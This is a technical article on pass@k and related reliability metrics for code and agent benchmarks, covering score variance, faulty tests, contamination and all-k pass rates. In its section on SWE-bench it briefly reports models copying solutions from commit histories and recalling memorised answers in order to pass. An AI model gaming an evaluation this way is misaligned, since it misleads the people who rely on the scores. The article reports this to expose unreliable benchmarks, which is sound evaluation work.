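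For comparison, Song and colleagues measured how much HumanEval scores vary when the randomness is intentional. In their 128 runs at temperature 1.0, each with one sample per problem, GPT-4-Turbo's best and worst scores were 11 points apart, and those of Yi-1.5-9B, a small open model, were 27.5 points apart. On a multiple-choice benchmark, no model's scores differed by more than 3 points between runs, partly because that benchmark had 3,000 questions and HumanEval has 164.

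Independent sampling can't explain all of the spread on HumanEval. Yi-1.5-9B averaged 36.4%, so even if every problem had p = 0.364, the standard deviation between runs would be only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.364\times0.636}{164}}=0.038$$

or 3.8 points. Any other mix of problems with the same average would give less. The reported figure was 4.9 points, and three of the other six models also exceeded their limits. Something must have pushed many results in the same run up or down together, perhaps a random seed shared by all the problems. An error bar that assumes independent samples would then be too narrow.

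Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can also change which model scores higher. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B beat the larger Yi-1.5-34B by 67.7% to 64.6%, but over the sampled runs Yi-1.5-34B had the slightly higher average, 49.3% to 48.2%. Comparing one model's greedy score with another's sampled score is therefore misleading.

### The price of exact repetition

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to use routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, even if this leaves part of the GPU idle. With these routines, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds without the routines, 55 with an early version of them, and 42 with an improved version.

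SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, adopted the idea within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in deterministic mode. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

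In late 2026, deterministic modes are easy to find but still optional. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists the mode as off by default. vLLM is another popular serving program, and its *Batch Invariance* describes the equivalent mode as a beta feature that may reduce speed. The vLLM mode works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the tested models include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. A version is also available for some of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to vLLM Ascend's *Batch Invariance*.

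Evaluators can reproduce outputs exactly without greedy decoding. In SGLang's deterministic mode, they can draw 100 varied samples for pass@100 using 100 different seeds, then reproduce every sample later with the same seeds. The guarantee holds only for the same set-up, so a new GPU model or software version may change the results.

Higher precision is another option, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, and some outputs still differ. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a less demanding method that adds less than 4% to response times for small batches. It brings the outputs of different number formats closer together but doesn't guarantee that they will be identical.

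People who use a model through a company's servers can't turn on these modes themselves. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a best effort to repeat an output for the same seed. OpenAI also returns a "fingerprint" that identifies the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match, especially in long responses. These partial controls are also disappearing. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, notes that one of OpenAI's interfaces has no seed setting and another marks it as deprecated. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so users can't request greedy decoding.

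### Agents have more room to diverge

An agent works through many steps, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two agent programs, at two temperatures each, and ran every combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

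Temperature zero delayed the point at which attempts diverged but did not reduce the spread. With the model DeepSWE-preview, two attempts at the same task typically first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature zero, with nearly all of the work still to come in both cases.

Even at temperature zero, a small difference between two attempts can change the outcome. In one pair of attempts, the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

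Tools and environments can also add variation. A command may time out on a busy machine, a web page may change between attempts, or the same program may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. The experiment doesn't separate these causes from variation in the model's output, but anyone repeating an agent evaluation faces all of them together.

Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of two or three points, based on one run of each agent, may be pure noise. At the median standard deviation they observed (1.5 points), reliably detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36.

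Some newer models vary less. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and modify web applications, repeated its full evaluation three times for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by only 0.001 in the main results, which is too little to rank them. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

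Individual results can also vary between runs even when the average barely changes. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same agent, based on GLM-5.1, five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task in much greater depth. Agents had to improve a program that trains a model to predict flight delays, and the score was the chance that the resulting model ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of agent and language model each ran 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings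 came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Retraining from the same finished program changed the score by about 0.0002, so almost all the variation came from the programs the agents wrote.

### What this does to pass@k

A pass@1 score at temperature zero is one draw from a distribution. The distribution may be narrow, as it was for the small models on LiveCodeBench, but an evaluator can't tell from a single run. Fixing the seed on a hosted model doesn't remove the uncertainty either.

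Rounding errors leave the success probability p roughly constant over time, but other changes shift it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a hosted model's version, server load and request routing can change at any time. A slower server may also cause more attempts to hit the evaluation's time limit, which lowers p even if the model is the same.

Suppose p for a problem falls from 0.3 to 0.1 halfway through an evaluation. The true pass@10 is 97% before the change and 65% after. Pooling the samples gives an estimate of about 89%, which is wrong for both periods, and drawing more samples in the same proportions won't correct it. Comparing the pass rates of early and late samples may reveal the shift, but only if the evaluator spread each problem's samples over the whole evaluation.

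Making outputs repeatable does not make them correct. With fully deterministic greedy decoding, a model that fails a problem once will fail it every time. On the Django task, a fully deterministic set-up could have repeated either the failed attempt or the successful one. Choosing temperature zero for repeatability can also lower the solve rate. With one of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature zero, where its scores still varied between runs.

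## What do faulty tests and imperfect selection do to the score?

A sample that passes its tests may still be wrong. Four of the eight prime-number samples from Codex failed because they counted 1 as prime. If the tests had left out the number 1, seven of the eight would have passed, including the four incorrect ones.

Tests can also reject correct programs. For a single problem, let a be the probability that a sample is correct, r the share of correct samples that the tests reject, and f the probability that a sample is wrong but passes. The success probability that an evaluation measures is then

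$$p=a(1-r)+f$$

and the reported pass@k follows from this p, whatever the value of a. The table gives the reported scores for four invented problems, with the scores under perfect tests in brackets:

| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sample is ever correct, but 1% of samples pass | 1% (0%) | 10% (0%) | 63% (0%) |
| 10% of samples are correct, and the tests reject nine in ten of those | 1% (10%) | 10% (65%) | 63% (~100%) |
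| 50% of samples are correct, and the tests reject all of them | 0% (50%) | 0% (~100%) | 0% (~100%) |
| 50% of samples are correct, and each has a 20% chance of failing at random | 40% (50%) | 99% (~100%) | ~100% (~100%) |

On the first problem, the tests wrongly pass only one sample in a hundred, which hardly affects the score at k = 1. At k = 100, the evaluation will probably count the problem as solved, although the model has never solved it. The second problem has the same reported scores, but its passing samples are correct. Drawing more samples won't distinguish the two problems, because their pass counts will look alike. To tell them apart, someone has to read the programs or write better tests.

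The third problem limits how high the benchmark's score can go. Llama-3-70B never matched the listed answer to one question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even with 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues found that the listed answer was wrong.

On the fourth problem, the tests are flaky, meaning that they can give different verdicts on the same program. If a flaky test fails a correct program, a later correct sample can still pass, so the effect on pass@k shrinks as k grows. If it passes a wrong program, no later sample can undo the error, because pass@k needs only one pass. Suppose a model never solves a problem, but each of its wrong programs has a 5% chance of passing. Its reported pass@100 would be 99%. Requiring every program to pass three separate runs would cut that to about 1%, provided the verdicts vary independently. However, a correct program with a 20% chance of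 failing each run would pass all three only about half the time.

### Eighty times as many tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how many wrong programs HumanEval had let through. They gave ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem and asked it for difficult inputs, about 30 per problem. A program then altered these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. A sample passed only if its output matched the reference solution's on every input. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original.

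One of the wrong programs it caught had passed all of the original tests. ChatGPT had written the program to return the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. The program sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve the order.

Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% with greedy decoding. The largest falls, as a share of the original score, were 19.3% at k = 1, 24.9% at k = 10 and 28.9% at k = 100. These maximums suggest that weak tests do more damage as k grows, but this isn't true of every model:

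| Model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.4% → 62.5% | 88.6% → 82.1% | 94.0% → 91.1% |
| StarCoder, 15 billion parameters | 32.2% → 27.8% | 56.7% → 50.3% | 84.2% → 75.4% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.3% → 9.5% | 17.7% → 15.2% | 31.8% → 25.9% |

The drop grows with k for StarCoder, from 4.4 to 8.8 points, and for GPT-J, from 1.8 to 5.9 points. For ChatGPT, it shrinks from 6.9 to 2.9 points. A false pass changes a problem's result only if none of the k samples is correct, and with 100 samples ChatGPT nearly always produced a correct one. Weak tests therefore distort pass@100 most when a model is weak or the problems are hard for it. People are also most likely to report pass@100 in those cases.

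Better tests can change rankings too. With greedy decoding, two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. They led by only two and six problems out of 164, which is weak evidence that either model is better.

Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed the error.

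### Correct programs that fail

Brown and colleagues checked the tests behind their repeated-sampling results by running them on CodeContests solutions known to be correct. Of the 122 problems with Python 3 solutions, 35 had at least one correct solution that failed. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, some automatically generated test inputs broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. A model can still pass if its program happens to produce the expected output, so these problems resemble the second row of the first table more than the third. More samples raise the score partly by giving the model more chances to match an arbitrary expected output.

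On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which occasionally failed even the reference solution. Two of these problems involve Python sets, whose items have no fixed order. The reference solutions ordered the items explicitly, but some generated solutions didn't and passed only when the order happened to be right. Removing all the problems with flaky tests gave similar results overall, so flaky tests don't explain the gains from repeated attempts.

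SWE-bench Verified was supposed to fix such faults. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and published a set of 500 in 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training.

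For the first, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the description didn't mention. One task for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, so any solution that didn't use that name failed.
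- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. A task for SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3. But OpenAI considered 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), or 16% of the full set, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written.

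Even so, the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a survey of research on the quality of generated code. At that score it failed only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Either many of the faults were easier to get around than the reviewers thought, or the system had information that wasn't in the task.

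OpenAI found evidence that other models remembered parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1. In a separate test, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three reproduced the reference solution or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. A model that remembers the solution can pass tests that require details missing from the description. A rising score or a high pass@k may therefore reflect better recall.

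OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers reviewing separately identified 249. The two reviews disagreed mostly about tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

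Models can also pass without solving the task if they can access the answer during the evaluation. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### When a benchmark has no room left

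Benchmark saturation is easy to confuse with the flattening of pass@k, which happens on every benchmark. A benchmark is saturated only when the leading models score near the maximum with a single attempt. Increasing k can then barely raise the score, and faulty tests may account for a large share of the remaining failures.

HumanEval+ has reached this point. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested eight models on it, with five attempts per problem. They also ran the same models on their own benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Five of the eight were:

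| Model | HumanEval+ pass@1 | Business tasks pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.8% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.3% | 61.9% |
| o3-pro | 90.7% | 19.3% |

Each HumanEval+ problem is worth 0.6 points, so the gap between the top two models is less than one problem. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5, from 92.0% to 98.2%, includes the scores of six of the other seven models. Only o3-pro falls outside it, and it trails GPT-5.4 by only 3 points on HumanEval+ but by 46 on the business tasks. GPT-5.4's score rose from 93.9% to 97.0% with five attempts instead of one, which left five problems unsolved.

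*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, attributes most of the remaining errors on HumanEval and MBPP, an older set of short Python tasks, to noise in the datasets. This is plausible for the original HumanEval, which had 18 faulty reference solutions, but less certain for HumanEval+, which corrected them. Reading the remaining failures one by one would show whether noise is the cause, and this is practical when there are only five.

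Researchers have replaced these benchmarks mostly with longer tasks. Kadam lists DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode among the benchmarks that dominate model releases in 2026. Short problems can still be hard enough to separate models. On *DevBench* (2026), a code completion benchmark covering six programming languages, no model had a pass@1 above 44%. Using problems from programming contests held after a model's training data ends also avoids contamination. Kadam did this with LiveCodeBench Pro and got different results from those on HumanEval+, as described below.

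### Choosing without an oracle

A user without tests has to choose one of the k programs some other way, and the result depends on how well that method picks a correct one.

Chen and colleagues compared ways of selecting a sample from Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct, self-contained functions. A single sample solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems. With 100 samples per problem, an oracle with access to the tests would have solved 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest mean log-probability solved 44.5%, achieving about a sixth of the oracle's gain over a single sample.

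A program's mean log-probability is the average log-probability the model assigned to its tokens. It measures how typical the program is of the model's output, and needs no tests. Selecting the program with the highest sum instead of the highest mean could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Every extra token lowers the sum, so using the sum favours short programs.

More samples can widen the gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 per problem on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried selecting the most common answer, selecting the answer that a separate scoring model (a reward model) rated highest, and combining the two methods. The largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50%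 to 41.41%. Correct answers to the additional problems were very rare, and a majority vote can't find an answer that appears a few times in 10,000. The scoring model didn't pick out these rare answers either, though in principle it could have. Answers to mathematics problems like these are easy to compare, but two correct programs seldom have the same text, so a vote among programs would have to compare what they do.

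A user who has some tests is better off, but weak tests set their own limit. Suppose a user draws samples until one passes and keeps it. If the tests never reject a correct program, the probability that the chosen program is correct is

$$\frac{a}{a+f}$$

which doesn't depend on how many samples the user is willing to draw. A higher limit makes it more likely that something passes, but the program that passes is no more trustworthy.

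Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval's original tests to choose programs and the HumanEval+ tests to check whether they were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. For several of these models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single untested program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples would have let them catch up. An ordinary pass@k evaluation uses the same tests for both steps, so it would not have shown this difference.

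Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1, each false pass a penalty, and no pass a value of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. A limit helps even though the probability above doesn't change with the number of attempts, because that probability differs between problems. For example, an easy problem might have a = 0.5 and f = 0.01, and a hard one a = 0.005 and f = 0.01. On the easy problem, 98% of passing programs are correct. On the hard one, only a third are, so a passing program has a negative value on average. With a limit of one attempt, the average value over the two problems is 0.21. It peaks at 0.36 with four attempts, by which time the model has usually solved the easy problem. With 100 attempts it is −0.46, because the hard problem now produces a passing program 78% of the time. The reported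 pass@100 for the pair would be 89%, but the user would end up with a correct program only 62% of the time.

The limit comes from the tests, so better tests raise it. Most of the effect in the experiment came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The best number of attempts varied widely between models when the penalty for a false pass was small. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people. Outside a benchmark, a user often has to ask a model to write the tests as well.

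Recent models are noticeably worse at writing tests than at writing the programs. On the engineering tasks that Hamdi and colleagues studied, Gemini 4 Argon had a pass@3 of 95.9%, but only 53.2% of the tests it wrote accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty one in a prepared set. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 90.6% and 64.6%. A test that doesn't meet this standard may still reject most wrong programs, but the gap shows how far a system that relies on its own tests could fall short of its pass@3.

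Kadam compared ways of improving generated code, with the same number of model calls for each. One method generated 4, 8 or 16 programs and chose among them using a ranking based largely on a static analyser, which looks for likely problems in code without running it. On measures that the ranking didn't directly target, such as complexity, this method generally matched or beat asking the model to plan, revise its work or respond to a reviewer. In a wider comparison on one model, only one of 66 published techniques clearly beat it, about as many as chance would produce.

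But on two Gemma models, the chosen programs passed fewer of HumanEval+'s hidden tests as the number of samples grew. The ranking favored tidy code, and a larger set of samples gave more chances for a tidy but wrong program to be chosen. Unlike pass@k, the score of the chosen program can therefore fall as samples are added. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, none of the techniques clearly raised or lowered correctness. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, which the models have probably seen in training.

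### When does pass@k describe a real system?

Pass@k is the right measure for a system that can make k attempts, check each one with a reliable checker, and keep one that passes. Writing mathematical proofs for a proof checker comes closest to this, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Translating old code into a new language may also come close if the old program has thorough tests and its outputs are available for comparison.

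The attempts also have to be quick and inexpensive. A system that stops at the first passing attempt may make fewer than k attempts. With p = 0.2 and a limit of ten, it makes 4.5 attempts on average. With p = 0.01 and a limit of 100, it makes 63 on average and still finds no passing solution 37% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much money and time each attempt takes, including the time to run the tests.

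For pass@k to reflect what users will get, failed attempts must also do no harm. This is usually true of a program that runs in an isolated copy of a project, but not of an agent that works on live records. Li and colleagues analysed 79,853 failed attempts at their business tasks by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent finished normally after taking at least one action meant to change the records. In 67% of the failed attempts, the agent did this and the last tool it used returned no error message. The benchmark can measure pass@20 because it resets its records before each attempt. A company would have to notice that an attempt had failed and reverse any changes, such as a refund or an edit to an insurance claim, before trying again. For such an agent, pass@1 is a better guide to what users will get.

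## What can pass@k say about consistent success?

A company whose agent gets one try at each request wants to know how reliably that try will succeed. Pass@k doesn't measure this by itself, because a problem gets full credit as soon as one attempt passes. A higher pass@5 often means a less stable model. Some researchers nevertheless report pass@k as a measure of stability. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 924 hardware and firmware programming tasks, reports it "to quantify generation stability across independent samples".

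### Same pass@1, opposite behaviour

Suppose model A always solves half of a benchmark's problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem half the time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| Chance that all five attempts pass | 50% | 3.1% |

Model A gives the same result on every attempt at a problem, while each of model B's attempts has an even chance of passing. B has the higher pass@5 because its results vary, so at least one of five attempts usually passes. A's pass@k curve is flat from the first sample, which shows that an early plateau can indicate a consistent model. Dragoi and colleagues use the same pair of models to argue that pass@k hides reliability.

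Milletarì and Kundu found a milder version of this contrast in a real model. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen-3.8-27b by 4 to 15 points in each of five business settings. Pass@5 and pass@20 barely changed, so the pass@k curve flattened, while the chance of repeated success rose.

The results in *HardSecBench* also show why the stability reading fails. The prompts describe only what the code should do, and separate tests check for security protections that the prompts don't mention. These three models met almost the same share of the security requirements at k = 1:

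| Model | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 43.0% | 50.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 42.9% | 51.1% |

GLM-4.6 has the highest pass@5 of the three models, but this doesn't show that it is the most stable. A score can rise between k = 1 and k = 5 only through requirements that a model meets on some attempts and misses on others. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 2.8 points and GLM-4.6 gained 8.2, so Claude's attempts probably agreed more often. Much of that agreement came from repeated failures, since Claude's pass@5 implies that it would miss about 54% of the requirements on all five attempts.

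Outcome consistency is therefore different from consistent success. A model that fails every problem every time has perfect outcome consistency. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) similarly notes that repeated answers may agree because the model reliably solves a problem or because it reliably makes the same mistake.

"Stability" can also refer to the score instead of the model. *MaP* (2025) recommends pass@k for tracking models during training because it fluctuates less between evaluations. Pass@k can be steadier in this sense even when the model is very inconsistent. With five samples per problem, the standard deviation of model B's score on each problem is 22 points for pass@1 and 17 for pass@5, though both are computed from the same inconsistent outputs.

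### The all-k pass rate

The direct measure of consistent success is the probability that all k attempts at a problem pass, averaged over the benchmark. For a single problem with success probability p, it is $p^k$. If c of n samples pass, the unbiased estimate is the share of groups of k that contain only passes:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If seven of ten samples pass and k = 5, then 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only passes, so the estimate is 8.3%. If fewer than k samples pass, the estimate is zero.

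*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure for AI agents as pass^k, read "pass hat k". The agents handle customer service for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. An attempt passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain all the required information. Every attempt at a task starts from the same data and instructions to the simulated customer, but the conversation varies. The all-k pass rate therefore also reflects how well the agent copes when a customer words the same request differently.

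Yao and colleagues reserved pass@k for tasks with good tests, such as programming. An airline's customers can't rerun the agent until it books the right flight, so *τ-bench* also measures pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. This rate fell quickly as k grew.

*SALLM* (Siddiq, Devareddy and da Silva Santos, 2024) applies the same idea to code security. It defines secure@k as the probability that none of k programs has a detected vulnerability. If a model writes three programs for each of ten prompts, and all three are clean for six of the prompts, secure@3 is 60%. The paper also defines vulnerable@k, the probability that at least one of the k programs has a vulnerability. This uses the pass@k formula but counts vulnerable programs instead of passing ones. In theory, secure@k and vulnerable@k add up to 100%.

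To get the all-k pass rate from the pass@k formula, swap passes and failures, which gives the probability of at least one failure, and subtract the result from 1. The estimators for the two metrics also have the same standard deviation when the probabilities of passing and failing are swapped. With ten samples, the standard deviation of the estimated all-5 rate for a problem with p = 0.8 is 29 points, the same as for pass@5 when p = 0.2.

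The shortcut $(c/n)^k$ overestimates, on average, the chance that all k samples pass. It therefore makes an unreliable model look better, whereas the corresponding shortcut for pass@k makes a model look worse. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, a guide for developers, gives $(c/n)^k$ as the formula. When p = 0.7, the true chance that all five samples pass is 16.8%, but the shortcut averages 24.0% when computed from ten samples. Milletarì and Kundu add that a small standard error doesn't show that the shortcut is accurate, because the standard error doesn't include the bias.

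Raising a whole benchmark's pass@1 to the power k is a different mistake, which usually underestimates consistent success. For model A, it gives a 3.1% chance that all five attempts succeed, when the right answer is 50%. As with pass@k, evaluators need to calculate the rate for each problem and then average.

### Between one pass and all of them

Requiring every attempt to pass is strict, and some uses can tolerate an occasional failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, therefore define G-Pass@k, which requires at least a chosen share τ of the k attempts to pass. Its estimator adds up the probabilities of every acceptable number of passes in a random group of k:

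$$\sum_{j=\lceil \tau k\rceil}^{k}\frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\lceil\tau k\rceil$ is τk rounded up to a whole number. If τ is so small that one pass is enough, this is pass@k, and if τ = 1, it is the all-k pass rate. For five attempts, the two invented models score:

| Passes required | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 50% | 96.9% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 50% | 81.3% |
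| At least 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 50% | 18.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 50% | 3.1% |

A majority requirement can't distinguish the two models, even though they behave very differently. To avoid relying on one threshold, Liu, Liu and colleagues also report an average over the stricter ones, which for 16 attempts are 9 through 16 passes. Their estimator is unbiased for any n of at least k, and a larger n only makes it less noisy, although they describe it as an approximation that works best when n is much larger than k.

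The threshold can also apply to p itself, as in Dragoi and colleagues' minimum success rate. They call the share of problems that reach it Cover@τ, where τ is the minimum. For model A, it is 50% at every threshold above zero. For model B, it is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero beyond. The average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is pass@1, so the two models tie again on the average. Writing G(τ) for Cover@τ, Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of the same curve, and a parallel calculation gives the all-k pass rate:

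$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}G(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad \text{all-}k=\int_0^1 k\,\tau^{k-1}G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At k = 5, pass@5 puts 67% of its weight on thresholds below 0.2, and the all-5 rate puts 67% on thresholds above 0.8, so they mostly summarize opposite ends of the same curve. A model whose Cover@τ is higher at every threshold scores higher on both measures, but which of two real models has the higher Cover@τ often depends on the threshold. Dragoi and colleagues trained one model with GRPO and another with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested both on calculus problems. Their pass@1 scores were close, at 59.7% and 57.9%. The GRPO model reached a success rate of 0.2 on more problems (66% against 60%), while the PPO model reached 0.8 on more problems (56% against 49%).

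Cover@τ is harder to estimate than G-Pass@k because it depends on whether each problem's p reaches the threshold τ. A problem with p = 0.7 should not count at τ = 0.8, but with five samples it has a 53% chance of passing at least four times, which would put its observed pass rate at or above the threshold.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a successor of *τ-bench* to Southeast Asian languages, divides the all-3 pass rate by pass@1. This ratio is the chance that two more attempts succeed after the first one does. It is 100% for model A and 25% for model B. But a model that always solves 1% of tasks and never solves the rest would also score 100%, so the ratio is informative only alongside pass@1.

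### What two points on the curve contain

One pass@k score says little about consistency, but two can say a good deal. Setting k = 1 in the earlier formula for the gain from one more sample gives

$$\text{pass@}2-\text{pass@}1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is also the average rerun variance behind the earlier error bars. A pass followed by a failure is just as likely as a failure followed by a pass, so doubling the gain gives the probability that two attempts disagree. Pass@1 and pass@2 therefore determine all the possible outcomes of two attempts:

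| Result of two attempts at a problem | Average probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 2 × pass@1 − pass@2 | 50% | 25% |
| One passes and one fails | 2 × (pass@2 − pass@1) | 0% | 50% |
| Both fail | 1 − pass@2 | 50% | 25% |

In the earlier example of a benchmark with a pass@1 of 60% and an average p(1 − p) of 0.04, pass@2 would be 64%, and two attempts would disagree on 8% of problems.

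*Two Calls, Two Moments* instead obtains the same quantities by running a model twice on each problem and counting the pairs of outcomes. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) define an "average variance" for code generation that equals the estimated pass@2 minus the estimated pass@1. However, nearly all of their published values fit a version of the formula without the correction factor n/(n − 1), which makes those values 20% too low with five runs per problem.

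The same relationships can settle some comparisons even when pass@2 is missing. On the functional requirements in *HardSecBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher pass@5 than Claude Opus 4.5 (98.9% to 98.0%) but a lower pass@1 (95.4% to 97.1%). Since pass@2 can't exceed pass@5, two attempts by Opus must both meet a requirement at least 2 × 97.1 − 98.0 = 96.2% of the time. Two attempts by Sonnet can both succeed at most 95.4% of the time, because they can't both succeed more often than one does. Opus therefore succeeds more consistently, despite its lower pass@5.

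### Recovering longer runs of success

For longer runs, the all-k pass rate follows from the pass@k scores at every value from 1 to k. The starting point is to write p as 1 − (1 − p) and expand the power:

$$p^k=\sum_{j=0}^{k}(-1)^j\binom{k}{j}(1-p)^j$$

Each $(1-p)^j$ is 1 minus the problem's pass@j. The ones cancel, because the binomial coefficients with alternating signs add up to zero. Averaging over the problems then gives

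$$\text{all-}k=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(-1)^{j+1}\binom{k}{j}\,\text{pass@}j$$

For model B and k = 3, this is 3 × 50% − 3 × 75% + 87.5% = 12.5%, which is indeed 0.5³.

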